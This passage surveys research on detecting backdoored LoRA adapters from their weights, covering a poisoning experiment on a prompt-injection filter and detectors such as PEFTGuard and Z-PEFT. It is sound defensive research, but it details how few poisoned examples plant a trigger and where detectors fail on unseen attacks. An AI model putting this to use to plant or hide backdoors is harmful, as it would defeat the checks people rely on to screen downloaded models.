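Lelle made the most detailed controlled comparison of adapter weights. The task was the security filter described earlier, which labels prompts as harmless or as injections. The main base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. The clean dataset had 546 training examples and 116 test examples, 60 of them injections.

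To make a poisoned version, Lelle copied some of the injections, put a fixed trigger phrase in front of each copy and labelled the copies harmless. Lelle then added them to the clean data without replacing any of it. All the adapters in the main experiment had rank 16 and were trained for the same number of steps.

With up to 10 poisoned examples, the backdoor did not work. With 25 out of a total of 571 examples (4.4%), the filter passed all 60 test injections that carried the trigger. The poisoned adapter and one trained without poison both got 111 of the 116 clean test prompts right (95.7%).

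Lelle then trained three adapters with each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. Average attack success rose from 31% at 15 examples to 56% at 19 and 94% at 24. In the middle of this range, results varied widely between runs with the same number of poisoned examples, so chance factors such as the choice of examples mattered a good deal. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout.

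The larger Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer poisoned examples. Average attack success was 26% with 5 examples, 85% with 10 and 96% with 15. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher. At least in this pair of models, the backdoor was easier to install in the more capable model and no easier to notice.

### A clear weight signal in the small model

Lelle's adapters for the 1.5B model change 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. For each matrix, Lelle measured the typical size of a weight change as the root mean square of the entries of BA (its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries). The most successful statistic was the standard deviation of these 196 numbers, which is high when training changes some matrices much more than others.

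Lelle compared four clean adapters with the 30 poisoned ones trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The values, in units of 10⁻⁵, ranged from 10.24 to 10.52 for the clean adapters and from 10.62 to 11.19 for the poisoned ones. Every poisoned adapter, including those whose backdoors worked only about a third of the time, had a higher value than every clean one, so the AUC was 1.000.

However, the gap between the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one was only 0.10, about a third of the range of the four clean adapters. Lelle describes the gap as roughly ten times the clean adapters' spread, but the published values do not support that.

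Other measures of size also did well. The average size of the changes across all matrices had an AUC of 0.983. Statistics designed to detect a few dominant singular values were close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. In these adapters the backdoor came with slightly larger changes in many matrices rather than one unusually strong direction.

The increase was greatest in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Changes there were 1.9% to 2.9% larger in poisoned adapters, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The 2024 experiments on Llama 2 also suggest a link between backdoors and the feed-forward layers. Deleting the feed-forward part of a backdoored mathematics adapter cut the rate of inserted company names from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the mathematics score.

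### Why the signal disappeared in the larger model

Lelle repeated the measurement on Qwen 2.5 7B with four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones. This time the two groups' values overlapped almost completely. In the table, the shift is the difference between the average poisoned and average clean values, and the noise is the standard deviation of the clean adapters' values.

| Spread of the typical changes (units of 10⁻⁵) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
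|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Poisoned adapters | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| Shift | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Noise | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Shift divided by noise (from unrounded values) | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUC predicted by the normal model | 0.999 | 0.57 |
| AUC measured | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The shift shrank to about a ninth of its former size while the noise roughly doubled. With the two shift-to-noise ratios, the earlier formula, AUC = Φ(s/√2), predicts 0.999 and 0.57. The first is almost exactly what Lelle measured. The second is somewhat below the measured value, but four clean and 19 poisoned adapters form only 76 pairs, and the sampling error of the measured AUC is about 0.14 by a standard approximation. The measured value is therefore compatible with both the prediction and random guessing.

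No other statistic made the method reliable. Lelle tried 19, and the best had an AUC of 0.697. With its threshold set just high enough to pass all four clean adapters, it flagged 9 of the 19 poisoned ones.

The main source of noise was the random seed, which determined the starting values of the LoRA matrices, the order of the training examples and the choice of injections to poison. Because A starts from random values, two runs can learn the same task and finish with different products BA.

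At 7B, the training seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. Adapters trained with seed 1 had values between 5.73 and 6.00 across all poison counts, while those trained with seed 42 ranged from 6.23 to 6.42. A heavily poisoned adapter trained with seed 1 therefore scored below a clean one trained with seed 42. Varying the poison count with the seed fixed moved the statistic by at most 0.27, compared with as much as 0.64 when the seed changed and the poison count was fixed.

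Even the small remaining shift may be partly due to the seed. Seed 42 gave the highest values, and nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used it, compared with one of the four clean ones.

In the 7B group, the statistic did not register even the backdoors that worked well. The three adapters with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success of 96%, but their average value on the statistic was 6.13, the same as the clean average. So the group was not harder only because it included adapters with as few as three poisoned examples, whose backdoors hardly worked.

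Lelle suggests that the larger model was already closer to being able to do the task, so training had to change each matrix less. The typical changes were less spread out at 7B, which fits this explanation, but the experiments do not test it. A laboratory could remove much of the noise by comparing each poisoned adapter with a clean one trained from the same seed, but a user does not have that clean adapter.

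### Other ranks and another model family

Lelle also trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 32 for the 1.5B model. With 25 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 53% for the rank-8 adapters and reached 100% for the rank-32 adapters. Clean accuracy was about 96% at both ranks. The lower rank weakened the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy, but it didn't prevent the backdoor, and a malicious publisher can choose a higher rank.

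The spread statistic again separated clean from poisoned adapters at each rank, but its values differed so much between ranks that a threshold set at one rank was useless at another.

| Rank | Clean adapters (units of 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned adapters | Flagged by the rank-16 threshold of 10.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75 to 8.13 | 8.29 to 8.55 | None, clean or poisoned |
| 16 | 10.24 to 10.52 | 10.62 to 11.19 | All poisoned, no clean |
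| 32 | 12.55 to 12.81 | 13.04 to 13.43 | All, clean and poisoned |

A defender can fix this particular problem by reading the adapter's rank from the file and using a separate threshold for each rank. Still, the example gives an idea of how much clean adapters can vary, since moving from rank 8 to rank 32 changed the clean values about ten times as much as poisoning did at rank 16.

Lelle also tested a different model family, using Meta's Llama 3.2 1B with three clean adapters and three trained on 25 poisoned examples. The backdoor was less dependable here, working well in two of the poisoned adapters but only about 30% of the time in the third. The spread statistic failed, with an AUC of 0.556, but the average size of the changes separated the two groups perfectly. The lowest average among the poisoned adapters was 1.1% above the highest among the clean ones.

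| Base model | Rank | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of changes | AUC, average size of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 3 and 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 3 and 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

For a defender, choosing a new statistic is harder than setting a new threshold. Setting a threshold takes only clean adapters, which the defender can train. To learn which statistic works for a new base model, the defender also needs poisoned adapters for that model, made with a method similar to the unknown attacker's. The defender could avoid this choice by using every statistic at once and flagging any unusual value, but that would cause more false alarms.

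The groups are also small. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the poisoned ones higher. Lelle examined many statistics, so one or two perfect scores could arise by luck. Four statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly. Luck is a less likely explanation for these because all four had also differed in the same direction between clean and poisoned adapters in the 1.5B experiment, but they are related measurements, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

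### How far the weight results can be trusted

The perfect result at 1.5B is unlikely to be an accident, since it involved 30 poisoned adapters, but the false positive rate is less certain. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean values, so none of those four could cause a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter from the same procedure would have a one in five chance of exceeding that threshold. A hub where most adapters are clean could not use a detector with a false positive rate near 20%. Lelle acknowledges that the threshold describes these four adapters and not clean adapters in general.

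All the clean adapters at a given size and rank also shared one dataset and one training procedure. The noise of 0.11 at 1.5B therefore reflects only random variation between runs of the same training. Clean adapters from many publishers would vary far more, which would lower the ratio of 4.2.

The poisoned adapters also varied little. Every adapter performed the same two-way classification, and all the weight results come from a single trigger. Lelle tested a second trigger only on the 1.5B model, and only by running the model, not by analyzing its weights. With 25 poisoned examples, the second trigger worked 79% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the first. How a backdoor in a chatbot or programming assistant would change the weight statistics is an open question.

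It is also unclear whether the spread statistic detects the backdoor or something that accompanies it. Lelle's 1.5B measurements include one adapter each trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. None had a working backdoor (attack success was 0%, 0% and 1.7%), yet their spread values were 10.60, 11.01 and 11.13, all above the clean limit of 10.52. The adapter trained on 10 poisoned examples scored higher than the average for those trained on 20, whose backdoors worked most of the time.

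One explanation is that the statistic responds to the extra training examples, which contradict the rest of the data. The model has to label a prompt an injection in one place and harmless in another, and fitting both may require larger weight changes. Catching a failed attack might still be useful to a defender, but a harmless dataset with a few wrong labels could have the same effect, and Lelle's clean adapters had no extra examples. A control could add the same injections with the same trigger phrase and label them correctly, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did for their backdoored models. If these adapters also scored above 10.52, the statistic would be detecting the added data and not the backdoor.

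## Detectors trained on collections of clean and poisoned adapters

Lelle picked weight statistics by hand and calibrated them on a few clean adapters. Other researchers make hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters and train a classifier to tell the two apart. This is a form of weight space learning, which *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes as predicting a neural network's properties directly from its parameters.

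Training such a detector takes four steps:

1. The defender trains many adapters for one base model, some on clean data and some on data with poisoned examples, and labels each adapter as clean or poisoned.
2. A fixed procedure turns each adapter's weights into a list of numbers, called features, with the same length and order for every adapter.
3. A classifier reads the features and outputs a score. Training adjusts the classifier until poisoned adapters score high and clean ones score low.
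4. The defender sets a threshold and checks the classifier on adapters that played no part in its training.

Once a detector is trained, checking a new adapter requires only the adapter's weights. The detectors below differ mainly in the features they use, which range from every entry of the weight difference to 20 summary statistics.

### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 adapters

Sun and colleagues built the PADBench collection, with 5,900 clean and 7,400 poisoned adapters. For most settings they trained 250 clean and 250 poisoned adapters, each on its own random sample of one dataset. The tasks were judging film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, answering questions and following general instructions. For the poisoned adapters, 5% of the training examples carried the trigger. For film reviews and news, the backdoor made the model give one particular label. For the other language tasks, it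 made the model produce an insult or toxic text.

The PEFTGuard detector normally uses an adapter's changes to the query and value matrices, two of the four main matrices in each attention layer. The query and key matrices determine which other tokens a token draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix passes the result on. PEFTGuard multiplies B by A to get ΔW for each matrix it uses, then stacks the results from all layers. Using the product gives adapters of different ranks the same shape, and different pairs of B and A with the same product give the detector the same input.

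Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the stack contains 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole input, compresses the stack. A few ordinary neural network layers then classify the adapter as clean or poisoned.

The detector's accuracy depends on how it compresses the weight changes. On one set of news adapters, the convolutional version was right 98% of the time. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with the largest value in each region, accuracy fell to 89%. With simple averages it fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Positive and negative weight changes cancel in an average, so the signal probably lies in local patterns or extreme values.

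PEFTGuard was highly accurate on attacks like those in its training set. Across 11 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama 2 7B, average accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100%, and AUC was at least 0.984. Accuracy was at least 98.3% for each of seven base models and at least 98.0% for each of five methods of training adapters, including LoRA. It was also above 99% for an image classifier and for a model that answers questions about images. A typical test set had 100 adapters, so an accuracy of 98.3% means one or two mistakes per test.

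Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with MNTD, an older detector that runs the suspect model on a learned set of inputs and classifies its internal responses. MNTD reached 88% on film-review adapters but only 51% on instruction-following adapters, on which PEFTGuard made no mistakes.

The classifier reached 97% accuracy and an AUC of 0.995 when trained on 100 adapters, half of them poisoned. With 200 or more, its accuracy was 100%. Each case used another 40 adapters for validation.

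A hundred examples would normally be far too few for an input of a billion numbers. The result suggests that the poisoned adapters in this experiment all differed from the clean ones in much the same way, which is plausible because they shared a trigger, a kind of harmful output and a poisoning rate. A defender who already knows the attack could therefore build a detector with moderate resources, but someone who downloads a stranger's adapter doesn't have this knowledge.

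### Twenty numbers in place of a billion

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, by Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, uses far fewer features. The first version, from February 2026, added together the updates to the four attention matrices in one layer and computed five statistics of the sum. The revised version, retitled *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computes the five statistics separately for each matrix, which gives 20 features.

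Four of the statistics depend only on the singular values of ΔW. The table works them out for two small examples.

| Statistic | Formula | Singular values 4, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 2, 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 4.36 | 3.61 |
| Top share | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Spectral entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in the total | 1.15 | 1.35 |

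Both sets of singular values add up to 7, but the first is more concentrated, with a higher top share and a lower entropy. Its shares are 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7, so its entropy is 0.32 + 3 × 0.28, or about 1.15. The highest possible entropy for four singular values is ln 4, about 1.39, when all four are equal.

The fifth statistic is the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW. If m is the mean of the entries, the kurtosis is the average of (x − m)⁴ over all entries x, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are much farther from m than the rest.

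The detector then expresses each statistic relative to the clean adapters:

z = (value − average of the clean adapters) / (standard deviation of the clean adapters).

If clean adapters had an average top share of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a top share of 0.57 would give z = 2.2. Logistic regression multiplies each z by a learned coefficient w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

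P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)).

The threshold comes from a validation set. If every poisoned adapter there scores above every clean one, the threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. Otherwise, it is the score that gives the largest difference between the true and false positive rates.

### Why a backdoor might concentrate the spectrum

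Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a simple rule and that simple rules dominate the weight update. The simplest backdoor gives one fixed response whenever the trigger is present. A weight matrix can implement its part of this rule with a single rank-one term, σuvᵀ, where v responds to the trigger and u pushes the output toward the attacker's answer.

Suppose clean training alone would give ΔW four singular values of 1. If the backdoor adds 3 to one of them, they become 4, 1, 1 and 1. The largest value's share of the sum rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and the entropy falls from 1.39 to 1.15.

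A narrow, harmless task can also concentrate the spectrum. For example, an adapter that makes a model reply in one fixed format also ties a recognizable kind of input to a small range of outputs. Rank 1 was enough for Hu and colleagues' database task, and any rank-1 adapter has a top share of 1 and an entropy of 0, the most extreme values possible, even if it is harmless. A backdoor with more varied behaviour, however, may need many directions and leave the spectrum fairly even.

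The evidence for the theory is mixed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 tokens most promoted by the strongest direction of the output matrix in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The attack's payload, the output it was meant to produce, was a fixed word. They recorded the position in the list of the first token belonging to that word, or 21 if none appeared. The average was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 for adapters with 1% poisoned data, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%. The strongest direction therefore promoted the payload when enough of the data was poisoned, but it rarely did so at 1%.

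Statistics designed to detect a few dominant singular values performed close to chance on Lelle's adapters, which does not fit the theory. These adapters differ in two ways that could explain the result. They spread the update over 196 matrices, and the backdoor's answer was a label that clean adapters also used.

The first version of the paper cites two earlier works in support of the theory, but neither tested it on poisoned adapters. One introduced Spectral Signature. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) explains that this method applies singular value decomposition to a model's internal representations of its training examples to find the poisoned ones. The other, by Luong and Chen, concerns backdoors already in the base model.

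### Perfect scores on three model families

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated their detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The clean adapters were trained on standard datasets for instruction following, mathematics, question answering and programming. Half of the poisoned adapters had rare tokens as triggers, and the other half had particular phrases or patterns. The test set had 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters.

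The first version of the detector correctly classified 49 of the 50 clean adapters and 48 of the 50 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%. The revised version made no mistakes on Llama, Qwen or Gemma adapters.

Single features were less dependable. Some separated clean from poisoned adapters well in one model family, but none was the best in all three. A high value of the same feature could be suspicious in one family and a low value suspicious in another, which is evidence against a universal link between backdoors and concentrated spectra. Combining the 20 features lets the classifier learn a separate pattern for each family.

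Families also differed from each other more than clean adapters differed from poisoned ones. In an analysis of 2,104 adapters, the average cosine similarity of the spectral features was 0.322 for pairs from the same family and −0.154 for pairs from different families. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.) A defender therefore needs a new labelled collection of clean and poisoned adapters for each new family.

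The first version also works through the calculation for one poisoned adapter, but the numbers cannot all belong to the same matrix. The largest singular value is 8.5 and makes up 0.92 of the sum of all the singular values, so that sum is about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can never exceed the sum, but the example gives a norm of 12.3. This inconsistency is a reason to want an independent replication, though it does not show that the reported accuracy is wrong.

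### The same kind of statistics for every attention head

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) aims to describe an adapter with more than 20 numbers but fewer than a billion. Each attention layer has several heads, which process the text in parallel, and each head has its own rows in the query and value matrices. A change confined to one head might hardly affect the singular values of the whole matrix, so Z-PEFT computes its statistics for each head separately.

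In Llama 2 7B, the query matrix has 4,096 rows and the layer has 32 heads, so each head has 128 rows. If B_h is the part of B that belongs to head h, the update for that head is

ΔW_h = B_h A.

Z-PEFT computes 16 numbers for each such block. Eight are the block's eight largest singular values. The other eight include the top share, the entropy, several measures of size and two measures of how many directions the update uses, the stable rank and the effective rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 1.19 for the singular values 4, 1, 1, 1 and 3.25 for 2, 2, 2, 1. The effective rank is e raised to the power of the entropy, and it is 3.17 for the first set and 3.86 for the second.

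Z-PEFT also uses kurtosis, but computes it over the singular values rather than the entries of ΔW. Pitzalis and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of a few unusually large singular values. However, the singular values 4, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, 1 have the same kurtosis, because in each set one value differs from three equal ones, and it doesn't matter whether that value is larger or smaller. The classifier needs other features to distinguish the two sets.

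Z-PEFT computes these 16 numbers for the query update, the value update and, where their shapes allow it, the sum of the two. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 32 layers × 3 updates × 32 heads × 16 numbers, or 49,152 features.

| Detector | Input to the classifier | Numbers per adapter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard, Llama 2 7B | All entries of the query and value updates | 1,073,741,824 | Convolutional neural network |
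| Z-PEFT, Llama 2 7B | 16 statistics per head for the query and value updates and their sum | 49,152 | Logistic regression |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, revised version | Five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer | 20 | Logistic regression |

Z-PEFT's input is about 21,845 times smaller than PEFTGuard's. Calculating the features is also cheap, because Z-PEFT never multiplies out B_h A. It uses QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a product QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Applying this to B_h and to the transpose of A gives

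B_h = Q_b R_b and Aᵀ = Q_a R_a, so that ΔW_h = Q_b (R_b R_aᵀ) Q_aᵀ.

Multiplying by Q_b and Q_aᵀ does not change the nonzero singular values, so they can be computed from R_b R_aᵀ alone. For a rank-16 adapter, this matrix is 16 × 16, whereas ΔW_h is 128 × 4096.

In one experiment with 850 training adapters, Z-PEFT's features took up 164 MiB, and training finished in 31 minutes, including calculating the features. PEFTGuard's inputs would have needed about 3.3 TiB of memory, roughly 20,000 times as much. This was more than the hardware had, so PEFTGuard had to load its inputs from disk piece by piece and completed almost three passes through the data in 24 hours.

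Pitzalis and colleagues trained one classifier on Llama 2 7B adapters from 23 settings in PADBench that varied in dataset, attack, rank and adapter method. Its AUC on new adapters from the same settings was 0.9986 overall, 1.000 in 15 of the settings and at least 0.98 in the rest. Separate tests on four other base models gave AUCs between 0.991 and 1.000.

Pitzalis and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 97.9%, but they set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set. If 50 were poisoned, the detector flagged the 50 adapters with the highest scores. They chose this rule to measure how well the scores separate poisoned from clean adapters, and they point out that a real user would not know the number. The AUC does not depend on the threshold.

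The top share, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank measures moved the classifier's output the most, though their importance varied between attacks. No layer or head was consistently dominant. The detector apparently relies on many small differences spread through the model, as in the earlier calculation with sixteen weak features. These contributions explain the classifier's decisions but do not prove that backdoors cause the differences.

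### What the near-perfect scores rest on

The adapters in the test sets closely resemble those in the training sets. In most PEFTGuard experiments, all 500 adapters share a base model, a dataset and a rank, and the poisoned ones share an attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues drew their clean test adapters from four of the datasets they had used for calibration. Differences unrelated to poisoning are therefore small, as in the mystery shopping study by Berta and colleagues, so poisoning is easier to detect.

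With only 50 clean test adapters, a perfect score also does not rule out a false positive rate of several percent, even for new adapters from the same sources. A detector with a false positive rate of 5.8% would raise no false alarms on 50 clean adapters about one time in twenty.

The attacks are not very diverse either. About 62% of the adapters in PADBench come from settings built on a single instruction dataset, where the trigger is always the same phrase and the intended output is always toxic. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used two kinds of trigger and a fixed payload. None of these experiments included a backdoor with subtle effects, such as slightly worse medical advice or a hard-to-notice flaw in a program.

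The type of payload seems to affect how well these detectors work. Sun and colleagues got 100% accuracy with LoRA on Llama 2 7B for all three datasets where the backdoor produced insults or toxic text. The lower scores all came from film reviews and news, where the backdoor's answer was an ordinary label such as "positive". Z-PEFT's results were similar, with an AUC below 1.000 in seven of the eight settings with film reviews or news, but in only one of the other 15.

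Part of the signal may come from learning an output that clean adapters never produce. A classifier could then be detecting training on toxic text, whether or not a trigger controls the toxic output. An adapter trained on the same toxic answers without any trigger would test this, as would an adapter trained on the trigger with normal answers, like the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

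Some poisoned adapters in PADBench had weak backdoors, which Sun and colleagues included deliberately because even occasional toxic output is a risk. Those made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, gave the toxic response to only 11% of triggered inputs, but PEFTGuard still identified them with 100% accuracy when it had trained on AdaLoRA examples. This suggests that the detector responds to traces of poisoned training data even when the backdoor mostly fails, as Lelle's spread statistic did. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not report attack success rates, so it is unclear how many of their backdoors worked.

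Their rank-16 adapters are also unusual because each changes only the attention matrices of layer 21. Ordinary adapters usually change many layers, as Lelle's did. This restriction forces the task and the backdoor into the same four matrices, the only ones the detector examines. A publisher who trains all layers could leave a much weaker trace in layer 21 without trying to hide the backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared several layers and ranks, again using adapters that each changed a single layer. They used a separability score from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank mattered less, with layer 21 scoring 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. But three of the four measurements behind the score appear to come from the models' internal activations, so it is only indirect evidence about the weights.

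A classifier may also learn differences in how the adapters were trained that have nothing to do with backdoors. For example, if all the clean adapters in a collection were trained for half as long as the poisoned ones, a detector could score perfectly by measuring the size of the update. It would then flag any clean adapter with a long training run.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, none of them with a trigger. Ten were ordinary fine-tunes on example answers. Others learned from pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, to favor either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. A logistic regression on the singular values and directions of ΔW separated the ordinary fine-tunes from the adapters trained on reversed preferences with an AUC of 1.00.

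Since the two groups also differed in training method, that score does not show that the classifier recognized harm. A fairer comparison is between the adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences and those with reversed helpfulness preferences, because both were trained with the same settings. The AUC was again 1.00, but with only five test adapters. The classifier also failed on adapters that Paul had made by writing a chosen direction into the weights, scoring all of them lower than every preference-trained adapter. The spectrum therefore contains information about the training data and objective, but how a problem appears in it depends on how the publisher made the adapter.

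Developers can deliberately vary the training recipe so that the classifier is less likely to learn a fixed one. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to screen image-generation adapters for child abuse content without training on any harmful adapters. The adapters in its training collection were made with random combinations of learning rate, rank, optimizer and caption style. Among the backdoor detectors, Z-PEFT's test across 23 settings comes closest to this, with ranks from 8 to 2,048 and five adapter methods. But its training set included clean and poisoned adapters from every setting.

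## How the detectors fare on unfamiliar adapters and informed attackers

Trained detectors got their near-perfect scores on test adapters made much like the ones they were trained on. An adapter from an unknown publisher may contain a kind of backdoor that the training collection lacked, or use a different rank or format. The publisher may also have studied the detector.

### One trigger in training, another in the test

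Sun and colleagues tested how well PEFTGuard, which takes every entry of the weight difference as input, detects attacks it wasn't trained on. They used adapters that sort news stories by topic, with four kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, a rare word, a sentence structure and a writing style. They trained a detector on each kind and tested it on the other three. The table gives accuracy, then AUC.

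| Trigger in training | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | (familiar) | 54%, 0.851 | 54%, 0.892 | 64%, 0.965 |
| Rare word | 50%, 0.670 | (familiar) | 50%, 0.722 | 50%, 0.662 |
| Sentence structure | 61%, 0.845 | 57%, 0.828 | (familiar) | 95%, 0.986 |
| Writing style | 50%, 0.718 | 50%, 0.795 | 50%, 0.849 | (familiar) |

Accuracy was at least 98% on familiar triggers, but of the 12 transfers, only the one from sentence structure to writing style worked well. Both triggers rewrite a whole text instead of inserting something into it, which may make their effects on the weights more alike. But the transfer from writing style to sentence structure gave 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

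These attacks were also more alike than the word "unseen" suggests. The base model, news dataset and rank stayed the same, and all four backdoors made the model give the same topic as its answer. Changing only the trigger made most of the detectors nearly useless at their original thresholds.

### How a ranking can survive when the threshold fails

A detector can have an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.849 because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a detector flags every adapter that scores above 0.5. In training, clean adapters score below 0.1 and poisoned ones above 0.9. A new attack produces poisoned adapters that score between 0.15 and 0.4. These all rank above the clean ones, so the AUC is 1.0. But the detector flags none of them, so its accuracy is 50% if half the test adapters are clean.

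Something similar probably happened to PEFTGuard. The detectors trained on rare-word and writing-style attacks made no mistakes when tested on the same kind of attack, so they labelled every clean adapter as clean. Sun and colleagues used the same clean news adapters to test all four attacks. If the detectors labelled those adapters as clean every time, an accuracy of 50% on another attack means that they also labelled every poisoned adapter as clean.

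Lelle's spread statistic failed in a related way when the rank changed: the ranking survived, but the threshold did not.

A defender can lower the threshold without any examples of the new attack, for instance by setting it to flag 1% of clean adapters. Under the normal model described earlier, a detector with an AUC of 0.849 would then catch about 19% of poisoned adapters, and one with an AUC of 0.965 about 59%. A lower threshold would therefore recover part of the lost accuracy, but the detector would still miss many poisoned adapters.

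### Training on several attacks

Sun and colleagues improved the transfer by training on three kinds of trigger, then tested on the fourth. They used contrastive learning, which teaches a classifier to represent poisoned adapters similarly to one another and differently from clean ones. They also averaged the parameters of three trained classifiers. Accuracy on the unseen trigger rose to between 90% and 95%.

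Training on more kinds of trigger and averaging classifiers both improved detection. When sentence structure was the unseen trigger, training on only two kinds of trigger gave accuracies of 50% to 59%, even with both techniques. Training on three kinds without averaging gave an accuracy of 68% and an AUC of 0.972. Averaging three classifiers raised accuracy to 91% but AUC only to 0.993, so most of the accuracy gain came from scores that fit the threshold better. Sun and colleagues compared these designs on the unseen trigger, so the 91% may be slightly optimistic.

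Pitzalis and colleagues also compared three detectors by holding out one news trigger at a time. Their own detector, Z-PEFT, summarizes the singular values of each attention head. The second was PEFTGuard, with training limited to 24 hours. The third came from *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). Pitzalis and colleagues tested a version of it that uses five statistics, while the current version uses 20 from one layer. The last column of the table adds Sun and colleagues' results with their full training method.

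| Unseen trigger | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, five statistics | PEFTGuard, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 | 0.922 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 | 0.946 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 | 0.993 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 | 0.989 |
| Mean AUC | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 | 0.963 |

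Z-PEFT's lead over PEFTGuard seems to depend on the time limit. PEFTGuard's full method did slightly better on average, although the two papers' experiments may differ in other ways. Z-PEFT's clearer advantage is that it needs much less computation.

Even an AUC of 0.943 is much worse for a user than the 0.9986 Z-PEFT reached on familiar attacks. Under the normal model, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate falls from about 97% to about 46%.

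### Why the smallest detector did worse than guessing

The five-statistic detector's mean AUC of 0.468 is weak evidence about the effect of unseen attacks, because it also did badly on familiar ones. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same trigger, its AUC was 0.452 for rare words, 0.413 for sentence structures and 0.640 for writing styles.

The test did not suit the detector's design. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed it for all four attention matrices, but Sun and colleagues' PADBench collection includes only query and value weights for these adapters. The PADBench adapters also spread their changes over 32 layers, whereas the adapters in the original tests changed only the layer the detector examines.

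The result gives a reason to doubt that perfect scores on single-layer adapters will carry over to ordinary ones, but it does not show how the 20-statistic version would perform on adapters with all four matrices. The published tests of that version also used the same two triggers in training and testing, so its performance on a new trigger is unknown.

### A broader collection helps only sometimes

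Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a much wider mix of datasets, attacks, ranks and adapter formats, and held out one setting at a time. Compared with training on news adapters alone, this raised the AUC from 0.926 to 0.941 for rare words and from 0.989 to 0.998 for writing styles. The AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.936 for fixed sentences and from 0.910 to 0.878 for sentence structures.

Narrow training can work better when it happens to match the new attack. A Z-PEFT detector trained only on writing-style triggers had an AUC of 0.996 on sentence-structure triggers. But a defender who does not know the attack cannot choose the best training set for it.

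The weakest result was on the Alpaca attack, in which one unusual word causes a general instruction-following model to produce toxic text. Z-PEFT's AUC was 1.000 when its training set included this attack and 0.635 when it did not. By the same calculation as before, a detector with an AUC of 0.635 would catch only about 3% of poisoned adapters at a 1% false positive rate.

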